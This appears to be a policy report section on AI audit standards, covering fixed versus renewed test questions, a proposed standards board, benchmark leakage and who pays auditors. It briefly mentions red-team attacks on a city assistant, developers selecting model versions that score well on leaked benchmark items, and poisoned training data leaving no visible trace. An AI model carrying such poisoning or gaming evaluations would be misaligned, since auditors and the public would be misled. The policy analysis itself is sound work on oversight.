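One argument for common standards is that they make results comparable. When two testers attacked the city's assistant, they reached 3 of 40 goals (7.5%) on the first try and 9 of 40 (22.5%) within 50 tries. One supplier could advertise the first figure while a rival with an equally safe product reported the second. A standard that fixed the number of tries, the testers' access and the definition of success would prevent this.

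Another argument is that auditors who choose their own methods can compete by being lenient. In the first robustness test, the assistant scored 74% when all six answers had to agree and might have scored 90% if five had been enough. A supplier would prefer the second rule, and auditors who wanted its business would learn to offer it. Requiring every auditor to use the same rule would remove one way to compete on leniency.

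The main objection is that fixed tests quickly become outdated. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. In less than a year, for instance, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to handle images and a connected image generator. People also find new ways to use existing models. Many had assumed that text-only models could not carry out projects with several stages, until early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT did so by connecting several copies of a model. An audit that tested only the uses known at the time would have missed this capability.

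Test items can also leak. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, without the public knowing. Manheim and colleagues cite this case and point out that such access can spoil a benchmark even if the developer never trains on the items, because it can still choose the model versions that do well on them.

A legal duty may also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this is more likely when an organisation is assessed only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries about companies that volunteer for tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong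 legal requirements can prevent that.

Both can be right, because laws can require different things. A company that must pass a fixed list of questions has an incentive to prepare for those questions. Merely appearing to comply is harder when the company must admit an auditor who chooses new questions, though it can still give that auditor as little help as the law allows.

The objections are therefore stronger against fixed questions than against fixed methods. A standard could set definitions, marking rules, the number of attempts, the treatment of uncertainty and the contents of the report, while auditors renewed the questions each year. AB 1405 already specifies some of the report's contents. Fixing methods still carries a risk, because a law that required a faulty method would put the same fault in every audit. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and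 Technology, 2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

New questions also make it harder to compare scores from one year to the next. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing several systems on both the old and new questions. If the systems average 92% on the old questions and 88% on the new ones, the new set may be about 4 points harder. But some systems may already have learned the old questions, which would make the new set look harder than it is.

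### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to write standards for AI audits and revise them as systems and attacks change, with continuing input from developers, auditors, governments and the public. They distinguish standards for AI systems, such as "the assistant must not disclose residents' files", from standards for audits, such as "the auditor must attack the assistant from at least two accounts".

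The researchers want audits to examine how a company develops a system as well as the finished product, partly because an attacker may have poisoned the training data without leaving a visible trace in the model. They also want to change companies' attitudes to safety, and point to aviation, where the American regulator's assessments include employees' views of the safety culture. Another example is drug regulation, where the American authorities inspect manufacturers regularly and publish the results.

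The proposal deals well with the problem of rules becoming outdated, since a board can change a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. The evidence that it would work for AI comes from analogies, which are mixed. Manheim and colleagues themselves cite drug regulation as an example of capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. They also want to give auditors authority rather than standard procedures, which would help auditors pursue unexpected problems but make their results harder to compare.

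The researchers think industry-led standards lack credibility. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which is close to the arrangement the researchers reject. A board would be different only if people outside those companies controlled its appointments and budget.

### Who pays the auditor

California's higher tier resembles a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom, in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers choose their verifier and gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such a market will reward speed and low cost, because doing more than the government's minimum takes more time and money, and clients will leave verifiers that do so.

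His main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a competitor. The government also certified the agencies. Penalties for poor ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, but an agency that refused to compete would have lost customers at once.

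The comparison is strongest where the buyer does not bear the harm. Scholl accepts that building buyers often want strict fire rules, because their own building might burn down. A city has some reason to want a strict audit of its assistant, since errors lead to appeals and complaints. But a resident who loses her benefit suffers more than the city, and a disaster caused by a powerful model could harm people who had never dealt with its developer or customers.

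One remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that a company cannot choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this removes the competition that was supposed to encourage better methods. That is a serious objection to combining random assignment with Fathom's scheme, but a weaker one to random assignment itself, because governments or foundations could fund research on methods separately.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With a pooled fund, an auditor that published a harsh report would not lose a fee from the company it had criticised. California's rules on independence do not go as far. The state or a court will have to decide whether an auditor that earns, say, 40% of its income from one developer has an interest that would "reasonably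 be expected" to impair its objectivity.

Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as money. Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An auditor paid from a common fund could have the same worry if the company still decided who received access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and for companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A company that excluded one critic would then still be examined by the others. The city can do something similar by hiring the auditor itself and requiring in the supplier's contract that the supplier admit whichever auditor the city chooses.
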